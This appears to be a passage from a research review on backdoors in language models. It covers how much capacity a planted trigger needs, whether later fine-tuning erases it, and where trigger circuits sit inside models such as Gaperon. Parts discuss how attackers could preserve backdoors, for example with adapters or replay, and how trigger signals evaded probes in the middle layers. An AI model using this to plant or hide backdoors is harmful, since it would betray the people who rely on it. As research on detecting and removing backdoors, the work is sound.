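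The 690-bit estimate can also be far too low, because it gives the length of a description and training may not produce anything so compact. The 16 secret weights in Kaneko's arithmetic trigger can be written down in at most 160 bits, but the models memorized thousands of examples instead, which took more storage. The same could happen with a hidden objective. A model trained to favor a supplier might learn only a long list of cases, which would take far more storage than the instruction "Favor this supplier" and still wouldn't give the model that goal.

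### What happens when a full model learns something new

We can't infer a model's spare capacity from its total capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a small pretrained model on random sequences, and it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as a model trained from scratch. The test didn't require the model to retain what it had learned in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that this capacity was unused before fine-tuning.

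An attacker can also add parameters instead of relying on the model's spare capacity. A LoRA adapter is a small set of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. The smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues tried had about 12,000 parameters and stored 2.39 bits per parameter, enough for about 40 backdoors of 690 bits each.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether models could learn something new while keeping what they knew. They first trained a 6-million-parameter model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. The model was too small to do well in both languages, so mixtures that improved its performance in one worsened it in the other.

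They then compared two pretrained models. One was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation, and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. Both were then trained further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated. This technique is a form of replay, in which a model is trained on old material while it learns new material.

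The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one couldn't. A stronger penalty preserved more of its English but left it with less Spanish. Marek and colleagues conclude that the heavily trained model was close to full and had to overwrite old information to store anything new.

Next, they compared models of the same size that had trained for different lengths of time and, separately, models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). All the models had to reach the same loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Every model reached that target when the penalty was weak, but forgot a lot of English, while the small or heavily trained models missed it when the penalty was strong. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

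They found the same pattern when training moved from educational web pages to mathematics. Larger models forgot less at equal pretraining loss, with or without replay. But adding replay helped far more than making the model larger, and eliminated most of the forgetting. In the one test at a realistic size, they taught a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Replay prevented almost all forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

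The comparison at equal loss doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training data. A small model needs more training text to reach the same loss as a large one, so the larger models in these experiments were also trained on fewer tokens per parameter. The result supports the claim that models forget more when they have used more of their capacity, and a larger model trained on proportionally more text might have no advantage. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred how much capacity was used from size and loss without measuring the stored information. They also found that a higher learning rate in pretraining reduced later forgetting in models of the same size and loss, so capacity can't be the only factor.

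They also didn't test backdoors. When a model generates ordinary text for replay, that text will almost never contain the trigger, so replay wouldn't directly protect the link between trigger and response. It might protect the link indirectly by limiting how much the model changes overall. Replay more clearly helps an attacker who uses it while planting the backdoor, because it helps preserve the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. Nasery and colleagues did this when training their fingerprints, mixing in text from the original model.

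### How full today's models are

Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. According to Marek and colleagues, some models have been trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text but, at 3.6 bits per parameter, can store about 3.6 gigabytes.

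Most of that text is redundant, so the model didn't necessarily lose 99.9 percent of what was worth knowing, but there was always more to store. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorized less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. A full model can therefore keep learning, but only by giving up details.

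Storage may also become hard to use long before it runs out. Song and Ye found that the time a model takes to memorize random labels grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that the labels fill. Their formula gives about 20 passes through the data when the labels fill 5 percent of capacity and about 3,100 when they fill 50 percent. These models were trained from scratch, so the result may not apply to adding a few facts to a model that is already half full.

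*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in larger models. The researchers took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent worse afterward than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it was better before fine-tuning. They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have trained for long enough. It had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller model's decline began at about 2,500.

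To find out why, they trained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. One possible explanation is that longer training uses more of the weights' precision. Another is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights and which developers usually lower toward the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) argues that lowering it puts the model in a state where small changes to the weights cause large increases in error. If so, the model would be fragile even if it had spare capacity.

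Researchers have a similar dispute about quantization, a form of compression that rounds each parameter to fewer bits to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. If heavily trained models store more in each parameter, rounding should degrade them more, and two studies from 2024 reported that it did.

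Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant through trillions of tokens. It jumped only when the developers began lowering the learning rate. They also trained a model with 160 million parameters for different lengths of time, up to 100 billion tokens, and found similar damage each time once the learning rate had come down. So a model's sensitivity to rounding is not a reliable measure of how much spare capacity it has. The same problem weakens the noise experiment of Springer and colleagues, because although they lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, it fell over a longer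 period in the models they trained for longer.

Two other results show that heavily trained models learn less from new data, but they don't establish why. Liew and Kato (2025) found that the more tokens a base model has seen, the less it gains from additional pretraining (*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*). *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger models retained plasticity, the ability to keep learning, for more tokens, but the number of tokens grew more slowly than the number of parameters. If that holds at larger scales, a model with twice the parameters and twice the data would be closer to losing its plasticity than the original.

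As these models lost plasticity, meaning they became worse at learning, more of their units showed little activity. This fits poorly with the idea that idle neurons are spare capacity.

### Training longer and adding parameters

Training a model on more text or training a larger model on the same text would probably produce a better model, but the first reduces spare storage and the second increases it. Suppose a model has 0.6 billion parameters and has seen 6 trillion tokens, or 10,000 per parameter. Training it on another 6 trillion raises the ratio to 20,000 and uses up whatever room was left. A new model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the original 6 trillion tokens, has a ratio of 1,500 and more than six times the storage for the same text.

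Factual knowledge in released models is closely tied to their size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts. Parameter count explained 91 percent of the variation in scores across 93 models. After accounting for size, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones, although reasoning ability per parameter has improved quickly. Better training methods seem to fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but not more facts. This could be because models of a given size are already close to their storage limit, or because developers now choose data that teaches skills more than obscure facts.

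Li argues that if better methods fit the same skills into fewer parameters, they could also free some storage, at least until further training fills it. However, the flat trend in factual knowledge doesn't suggest that developers have left much of the freed space empty. Freed storage doesn't affect whether a 690-bit backdoor fits, but it could affect how much old information, possibly including the backdoor, the next round of training has to overwrite.

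## How greater width protects rare behaviors from common ones

Later training can erase a backdoor even from a model with spare capacity, because each update changes parameters that many behaviors share. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how strong the updates are and whether they change the parameters it relies on. The most detailed account of how width affects survival comes from Huang and colleagues' study of why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss. Their theory implies that a planted behavior should fade more slowly in a wider model, though it would usually still fade. Experiments on forgetting have had mixed results, and in the one with the largest language models, size made no difference.

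### Which features a model keeps

Huang and colleagues start with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It compresses each input into N numbers, where N is its width, and uses those numbers to compute the answers to many tasks. Each task depends on several features of the input. A feature's strength is how much the error on its task falls when the model represents that feature, and its utility is that strength multiplied by the task's frequency. If a task makes up 1 percent of the data and representing one of its features reduces the task's error by 0.04, that feature has a utility of 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004.

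Features don't overlap in this model, so each one takes up a whole dimension. The total error is the sum of the utilities of the features the model leaves out, so the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The model may leave out a task's features because the task is rare or because it is complex, meaning that its answer depends on many features that each contribute a little.

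Trained models followed this rule closely. When each of 32 tasks had a single feature of equal strength, a model of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. In a version with several features per task, training narrow models for ten times as long didn't help them learn the tasks they had missed, so too little training wasn't the cause. The exact count won't carry over to language models, because they do overlap their features, but the ranking by utility seems more likely to carry over.

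### When a rare feature holds its place

Suppose the i-th most useful feature of the common tasks has a utility of 1/i², and the rare feature has a utility of 1/2,500. A model of width 40 that has learned only common features keeps the first 40, and the weakest of them has a utility of 1/1,600. Replacing it with the rare feature would increase the total error, so if a batch of rare examples moves the model in that direction, common examples move it back. In a model of width 60, the weakest common feature has a utility of 1/3,600. Replacing it with the rare feature reduces the total error, so the rare feature stays.

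The critical width is the smallest width at which the weakest common feature has no more utility than the rare one. Here the i-th common feature has utility 1/i² and the rare feature has utility 1/2,500, so the critical width is 50. If the rare task becomes half as frequent, its utility falls to 1/5,000 and the critical width rises to 71. For a task a hundred times rarer than the original, the critical width is 500. If the common utilities fell as 1/i instead of 1/i², halving the rare task's frequency would double the critical width rather than raise it by about 40 percent.

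Width also limits the strength of the updates from common tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks, which sets the size of the update, is never larger than

2√(μ₁δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility of any common feature and δ is the total utility of the common features that the model hasn't captured. In the example, μ₁ is 1. A model of width 50 that has captured the first 50 common features has a δ of about 0.020, which gives a limit of 0.28. At width 200, δ is about 0.005 and the limit is 0.14, so quadrupling the width halves the limit. A model that has settled exactly on the best solution for the common tasks gets no push from them at any width. The limit matters once rare examples have moved the model away from that solution.

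A network can quickly lose what it has learned about a rare task between the task's appearances. Huang and colleagues analyze a single neuron that has to handle two tasks. When the neuron is mostly aligned with the common task, each step on that task removes a fixed proportion of its remaining alignment with the rare one. After G steps, about e^(−2ηG) of that alignment is left, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is 14 percent after 100 steps and about 0.25 percent after 300. With two neurons, one specializes in each task, and the network can retain what it learned about the rare one.

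To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned a little from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next one, while wide models kept enough to build on.

### Tests in language models

In their language-model experiments, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. Most of the growth in size came from width, which rose from 64 to 4,096. They mixed two new tasks into the training text. For the first, they gave 100 random words hidden values from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these words and a label, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means that the first word has the lower value. The models saw half of the 10,000 possible pairs during training,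 so to do well on the other half they had to work out the order of the words. The second task was to add the two values, starting again from 0 after 99.

These tasks ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. When each batch contained 10 to 100 comparison examples, larger models learned faster, but size otherwise made little difference. Models with the same general language ability did about equally well on the comparison task. When each batch contained only one example, the smaller models stalled while the larger ones kept improving. Models also did worse when the examples came in large groups with long gaps between them, even though the total number was the same.

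The team also measured how much ordinary text interfered with the comparison task. In the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task, they computed the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from the task. A cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The measured cosine averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

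An overlap of 0.10 is positive, which means that an update on ordinary text slightly helps the task. The problem is that the small model's overlap varied widely between batches, with a spread of 0.09 around the average, compared with 0.02 in the larger model. Geometry alone might explain much of this difference. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.07 for the small model's width of 192 and 0.02 for the larger model's width of 2,048. The comparison is rough because the gradients cover several neurons, but it suggests that wide models may avoid interference simply by having more directions available.

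The small models were also much closer to their storage capacity. After 210 billion tokens, the 20-million-parameter model (29 million counting all parameters) would have seen about 7,300 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model about 160. Marek and colleagues found that models forget more as they approach capacity, so these results can't fully separate the effects of width and spare storage. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models and more extreme frequencies might behave differently.

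They point out that teaching a task by including it more often in the training data might take fewer resources than making the model larger. An attacker could presumably compensate for a smaller model by adding more poisoned examples.

### When the trigger never appears again

Unlike the rare tasks in these experiments, a planted backdoor normally doesn't appear at all in later training data. Huang and colleagues didn't test this case, so what follows is an inference from their theory.

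At zero frequency, the backdoor has zero utility, so no width can keep it permanently as long as the common tasks have any useful feature left to learn. Suppose the backdoor takes up one dimension of a model with width 50, and the common features have the same utilities as before. The other 49 dimensions hold the first 49 common features, so the most useful missing feature has a utility of 1/2,500. The pressure to replace the backdoor is proportional to that utility. At width 100, the most useful missing feature has a utility of 1/10,000, so the backdoor should fade about four times more slowly.

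If the common tasks had only 80 useful features, a model of width 100 would have room for all of them. Once it had learned them, clean training would not change the backdoor, just as it never changed the weight on the unused coordinate in the linear classifier. Text probably has no such limit on the number of useful features, because a model can nearly always improve a little by learning one more obscure one.

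A backdoor fades slowly only if the later training resembles what the model already knows. Fine-tuning often teaches something new, such as an answer format or another language. The total utility left to capture is then high again, so updates can be strong at any width, and the backdoor survives only if they move the parameters in directions that don't affect it. Width should therefore protect a backdoor better against continued pretraining on similar data than against fine-tuning on unfamiliar material.

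The closest experimental parallel is *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), which measured how long any trace of unusual examples remained after they stopped appearing in training. For a language model with 110 million parameters, the team inserted random strings into a single training batch, some of them up to 100 times. Within 10,000 further steps, the strings were no easier to recover than ones the model had never seen. For a speech recognition model, the training data contained 20 copies of each planted phrase. The phrases became about 330 times harder to guess in the first 10,000 steps after the team removed them.

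Examples lasted longer if the team repeated them more often or if they were difficult for a trained model. Model size had little effect in the image tests, possibly because even the smallest model could memorize well. The learning rate mattered more. The team cut it to a tenth partway through training, and examples inserted shortly before the cut faded much more slowly than those inserted after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite what a larger update had written.

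A backdoor is usually learned from many consistent examples, so it probably starts out much stronger than a random string. The learning rate should still matter, so a backdoor learned at a high rate during pretraining and then fine-tuned only gently would last longer in a model of any size.

### Width and forgetting in small networks

Researchers have studied the effect of size on forgetting for years, mostly with ordinary skills instead of rare ones. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, show how it depends on the angle between the gradients of two tasks. One small training step on a new task changes the error on an old task by approximately

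−η × g₁ × g₂ × cos θ,

where η is the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ are the lengths of the two gradients, and θ is the angle between them. At right angles, the old task is unaffected. If the learning rate is 0.01, both gradients have a length of 1 and the cosine is −0.1, each step raises the old task's error by 0.001.

In one study, researchers trained small image classifiers on several tasks in a row, such as recognizing handwritten digits at five different rotations. When they widened a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units, the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 37 to 27 percentage points. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular, and later training changed the weights less. Adding layers did not reduce forgetting and often increased it. A network with 10 wide layers lost 29 points, while one with 28 narrow layers and about as many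 parameters (3.6 million) lost 36. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model forgets, because it also matters whether the extra parameters add width or depth.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also describe two kinds of model that can compute exactly the same functions but forget differently. One is an ordinary linear model, and the other puts two linear layers in a row. For a suitable pair of tasks, the ordinary linear model forgets nothing, while the two-layer version can forget some of the first task, presumably because both tasks use the same second layer. Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity can't capture this difference because it depends only on the data and the functions a model can compute. Two models could therefore have the same memorization capacity but keep a backdoor for very different lengths of time.

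*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) proves that extra parameters reduce forgetting in one simple setting, where a linear model learns one task and then a randomly rotated version of it. With many more parameters than training examples, the two tasks occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so learning one barely disturbs the other. The main term in the paper's upper bound on the added error is 66√(n/p), where n is the number of examples and p the number of parameters. The bound is therefore useful only above about 4,400 parameters per example, although forgetting in the paper's simulations shrank with far fewer.

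During pretraining, tokens far outnumber a language model's parameters, which is the opposite of the proof's conditions. Fine-tuning comes closer to those conditions. A model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 fine-tuning examples has 80,000 parameters per example. The match is still imperfect, because each example contains many tokens and real tasks are not random rotations of one another.

The benefit of extra width may also shrink as models get wider. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Guha and Lakshman, which found that each increase in width reduces forgetting by less than the one before.

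Some researchers doubt that width itself reduces forgetting. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), networks forgot more when trained to high accuracy. Their weights also changed a lot, even at widths greater than those used in practice. This casts doubt on the idea that wide networks forget less because their weights barely change.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. In lazy training, a network learns mostly by recombining its initial internal features, which hardly change. In rich training, the features change too. Greater width makes training lazier under the default network setup, so Graldi and colleagues compared this setup with one that keeps the amount of feature learning constant as width increases. Wider networks forgot less only under the default setup. They argue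 that long training also stopped width from reducing forgetting in the 2023 experiments, because it gave the features time to change.

In experiments that varied the amount of feature learning directly, forgetting rose sharply beyond a certain point, and making the network wider then no longer improved its overall performance. The best amount was about a tenth of the fully rich level in the main test, and it was roughly the same across network widths.

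If this applies to language models, whether a backdoor survives later training could depend more on the kind of training than on the model's width. A short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate probably changes a model's features very little, so a wide model might keep the backdoor. Long training on very different material would change the features more, and extra width might not protect the backdoor.

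### Forgetting in pretrained models

The strongest evidence that size reduces forgetting comes from pretrained image models. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained models on about 14 million images, then trained them to recognize five kinds of object, and then five others. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percent of its accuracy on the first five kinds while learning the second five, whereas one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a percent.

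Size gave no clear benefit without pretraining. Pretrained models might have forgotten less only because they were more accurate, so the team stopped their training on the first task early, when they scored the same as models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot the least. In larger pretrained models, the internal representations of different objects were also closer to perpendicular, which is consistent with less interference between them.

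Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting in the image models. Marek and colleagues found that it increased forgetting in language models that were nearly full, and the image models may have been far from full. In a preliminary test on language models, Ramasesh and colleagues also found that larger models forgot less.

More recent work on larger language models did not find this benefit. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, then tested their general abilities. The larger models started out better, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting was the same. Models of every size lost a substantial part of their earlier performance in becoming accurate on the chemistry questions.

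This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on images. The benefit of size may level off well below 3 billion parameters. The chemistry answers also came from GPT-4o, so the Qwen models of all three sizes had to learn to imitate the same outside source. Training may therefore have moved the larger models' answers almost as far as the smaller models', and forgetting may depend mainly on that distance.

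Shenfeld and colleagues do find that this distance, measured with KL divergence, predicts forgetting. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible answers on the new task. In a small image network, it explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent. The weights sometimes moved a long way without any forgetting, and small movements sometimes caused a lot of it. This weakens the explanation that wide networks forget less because their weights move less, but it is compatible with the explanation based on angles, since a long step at right angles to an old task does no harm to it.

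Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of skill on the new task, because it trains on answers the model already produces and so tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would rarely have given. When the team trained the small image network on labels that were correct but as close as possible to its existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

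None of these tests involved a trigger, and a backdoor could behave differently from the broad skills they measured. If the same pattern holds for backdoors, reinforcement learning should damage a backdoor less than supervised fine-tuning that teaches the same skill. An owner trying to remove an unknown backdoor might then do better to train on supervised examples that differ a lot from the model's usual answers, but the model would probably lose some of its ordinary abilities.

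## Where planted behaviors sit inside the network

In language models, the evidence suggests that a backdoor relies on a small part that detects the trigger and passes a signal to parts the model already uses for ordinary text. Backdoors in some small image and speech classifiers sit, roughly speaking, in neurons that ordinary inputs never activate. Clean training would leave backdoors in such neurons alone, and a larger model with more idle neurons would have more places to hide one.

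### Dormant neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argued that a network must have spare learning capacity if it can learn a backdoor and still perform its normal task. They looked for that capacity in dormant neurons, which output little or nothing on clean inputs, because earlier work had found that triggers activated some of them.

They tested three backdoored networks. One recognized faces, but identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the same person. Another recognized spoken digits, and a background noise made it answer with the next digit up. The third misread traffic signs that had a Post-it note on them.

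For each network, they measured how active every neuron in one late layer was on clean inputs, then removed neurons one at a time, quietest first. The pruning first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally, it reached neurons the network needed for clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to fall.

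A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the second phase ends, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent. By then, attack success had fallen from 99 percent to 0 for face recognition, from 77 to 13 for speech recognition and from 98 to 35 for traffic sign detection. The backdoors failed only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been removed, which means that much of the idle capacity was unrelated to them.

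Dormant neurons would also explain why a backdoor survives fine-tuning, since clean data should leave their weights unchanged, as with the unused coordinate in the linear classifier. The results fit this only partly. Fine-tuning without pruning left the traffic-sign backdoor at 92 percent, but it cut the speech backdoor from 77 to 44 percent and eliminated the face backdoor. The face backdoor must have relied at least partly on neurons that clean inputs activate.

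### Backdoors in working neurons

Liu and colleagues also showed that a network can use the same neurons for its normal behavior and a backdoor, so that pruning the least active neurons doesn't remove the backdoor. Pruning can fail even when the attacker isn't trying to defeat it. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) pruned six backdoored spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, until accuracy on clean inputs fell by 4 points. The attack's success rate didn't change in three of the networks. In the others it fell by 12 to 28 points on average, but the drop varied a lot between training runs.

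The team concludes that the neurons responding to the trigger also did normal work, though it inferred this from the failure of pruning. The networks were small classifiers for recordings from a motion-sensitive camera, with 0.5 to 17 million parameters, and the team left out the fine-tuning stage. The result shows that the idle-neuron account doesn't hold for every network, but it is weak evidence about language models.

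Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested whether backdoors occupy fewer of these parts than general ability does, in which case pruning should destroy the backdoor first. When the pruning removed whole heads or MLP layers, a backdoor that stopped the model from refusing requests did fail before general ability did. Removing individual weights throughout the model also cut attack success to about 2 percent, but it lowered the score on a four-choice knowledge test to about 30 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent.

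By contrast, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model got worse. *ToxScreen* concludes that this backdoor was at least as spread out through the network as the model's general ability. How spread out a planted behavior is may therefore depend on the behavior.

Studies also differ on which type of component matters most. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, found that MLPs carried the backdoor in toy models with 338,000 parameters. The attention heads were also necessary, but they could be the same as in a clean model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single attention head in certain layers of a 7-billion-parameter model cut attack success by 38 to 60 percent, and that different backdoors were concentrated in the same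 layers.

### Attention heads that triggers share with ordinary language

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that respond to these triggers. They ran the models on English passages with the real trigger and recorded each head's average output. Then they ran passages with a fake Latin phrase of the same length and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this made the French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method to find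 the heads that normally track language, comparing French and English passages without triggers.

They took the top ten heads from each search and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If five heads are on both lists, for example, there are 15 different heads in all, and the result is 5/15, or 0.33. Across the three models and two languages, the result ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give less than 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, relied on many of the same heads, so the language heads weren't a by-product of the backdoors.

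Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French training data gave those models backup routes. That is plausible, but it means the overlap alone doesn't show that the French trigger depends on these heads.

### The path from the trigger to French

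*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger is three words, split into nine tokens. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information from these tokens at the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 percent.

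This recognizer does not require an exact match. Five of the six possible word orders switched the language at least 96 percent of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, switched it 70 percent of the time. When the nine tokens were shuffled individually, only 12 percent of prompts favored French, compared with 98 percent for the intact trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to tell French from English. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer but labeled triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, so the trigger's signal doesn't look like French there. The signal was still present, because corrupting the state at a single position, at any layer tested, removed about 95 percent or more of the effect.

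The team describes the signal as traveling in a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. The evidence for the right angle is weak, because that direction was consistent across sentence pairs only in the first six layers. There was no stable direction to compare the signal with in the layers where it was best hidden. The evidence that the probes failed is much stronger, and a defender monitoring the middle of the network for signs of French would have missed this backdoor.

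The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 63 percent of the effect. The same block also handles ordinary French. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22 percent, though unevenly across prompts, and the team couldn't establish why.

These results differ in places from those of Lasnier and colleagues. Some of the strongest shared heads in their 8-billion-parameter results are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no part that clearly contributed. This may be because the two studies used different comparisons, and because a head can make a top-ten list with only a small effect. Sharing at the output therefore seems well supported, but how much is shared before the output is uncertain. The full path is known for only one trigger in one model size.

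### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined the same backdoors with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. They tested whether a feature was active only on triggered prompts, and separately whether removing it stopped the language switch or adding it caused one.

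Layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model contained almost perfect trigger detectors in the output of the attention heads, in the output of the MLP, and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. Removing the attention and MLP detectors had almost no effect. Removing features from the residual stream cut the rate of triggered French from 82 to 3 percent in the best run, and the rate of triggered German from 92 to 0 percent.

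Starting the behavior was harder. Adding a feature to the residual stream on ordinary English prompts produced French 89 percent of the time, but a similar intervention produced no German, which made up less than 1 percent of the training data. This fits the idea that a trigger redirects an ability the model already has, since a weaker ability would be harder to switch on with a single feature.

A feature's location also affects what it can do. In the last layer, the best French features tracked a choice the model had already made. Removing them didn't suppress the switch to French, and the rate of French rose from 71 to 77 percent.

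All of these autoencoders were trained on data that included the triggers, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do. When the team left the triggers out, the autoencoders still learned features that could switch English prompts into French or German more than 90 percent of the time. But passing the model's state through those autoencoders already suppressed most of the triggered behavior, so the team couldn't test whether the features belonged to the backdoor. The test did work in layer 26, where removing features cut triggered French from 75 to 39 percent and triggered German from 92 to 39 percent. An auditor using this method might find the mechanism that changes the language without finding how the trigger activates it.

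### What changes with size

In Gaperon, the French and German triggers overlap more as the models grow, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models used their extra capacity to keep behaviors apart.

| | 1 billion | 8 billion | 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten trigger heads that French and German share | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Layers with trigger features that French and German share | 0 of 10 | 13 of 27 | No reliable result |

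Lasnier and colleagues counted the heads, and Antoun and colleagues counted the layers. Antoun and colleagues couldn't get their autoencoders to train reliably on the largest model. In one autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter model, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. The larger model may have learned something like "one of the special phrases is present" and worked out the language separately.

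The trend comes from two similar triggers in one family of models. The measurements were noisier in the smallest model, which could have lowered its overlap, and the 8-billion-parameter model's autoencoders had twice as many features to choose from. The trend does not contradict the finding by Huang and colleagues that gradients overlap less in wider models, because they compared a rare task with ordinary text rather than comparing two rare tasks.

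The triggers didn't take up more of the network in larger models. Lasnier and colleagues found that, at every size, only a few attention heads responded strongly to the trigger. Even in the 24-billion-parameter model, the trigger's representation formed within the first four to seven layers.

### Eight backdoors in one model

Backdoors that share parts of a network should be hard to remove separately. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors. Two changed the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each backdoor's trigger was a different set of three rare words.

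To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1 percent of the examples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. A control model got the same training without any triggers. The control training used about 84 million tokens of clean text and left all the backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model working.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the same Llama model, the French backdoor stopped working after the team removed the German one or either of the two that changed letter case. Removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both, even though the language backdoors dated from pretraining and the team had added the lower-case one later.

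The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. They mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does. Alternatively, a fixed sentence may need its own stored link from trigger to words, while French, German and capital letters are styles the model already has.

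The explanation can't just be that the models learned to ignore any odd string of three rare words, because the triggers for "Bob" and "Alice" had the same form and kept working. In a small test with ten owl emojis as the trigger for positive text, removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one barely affected the emoji one.

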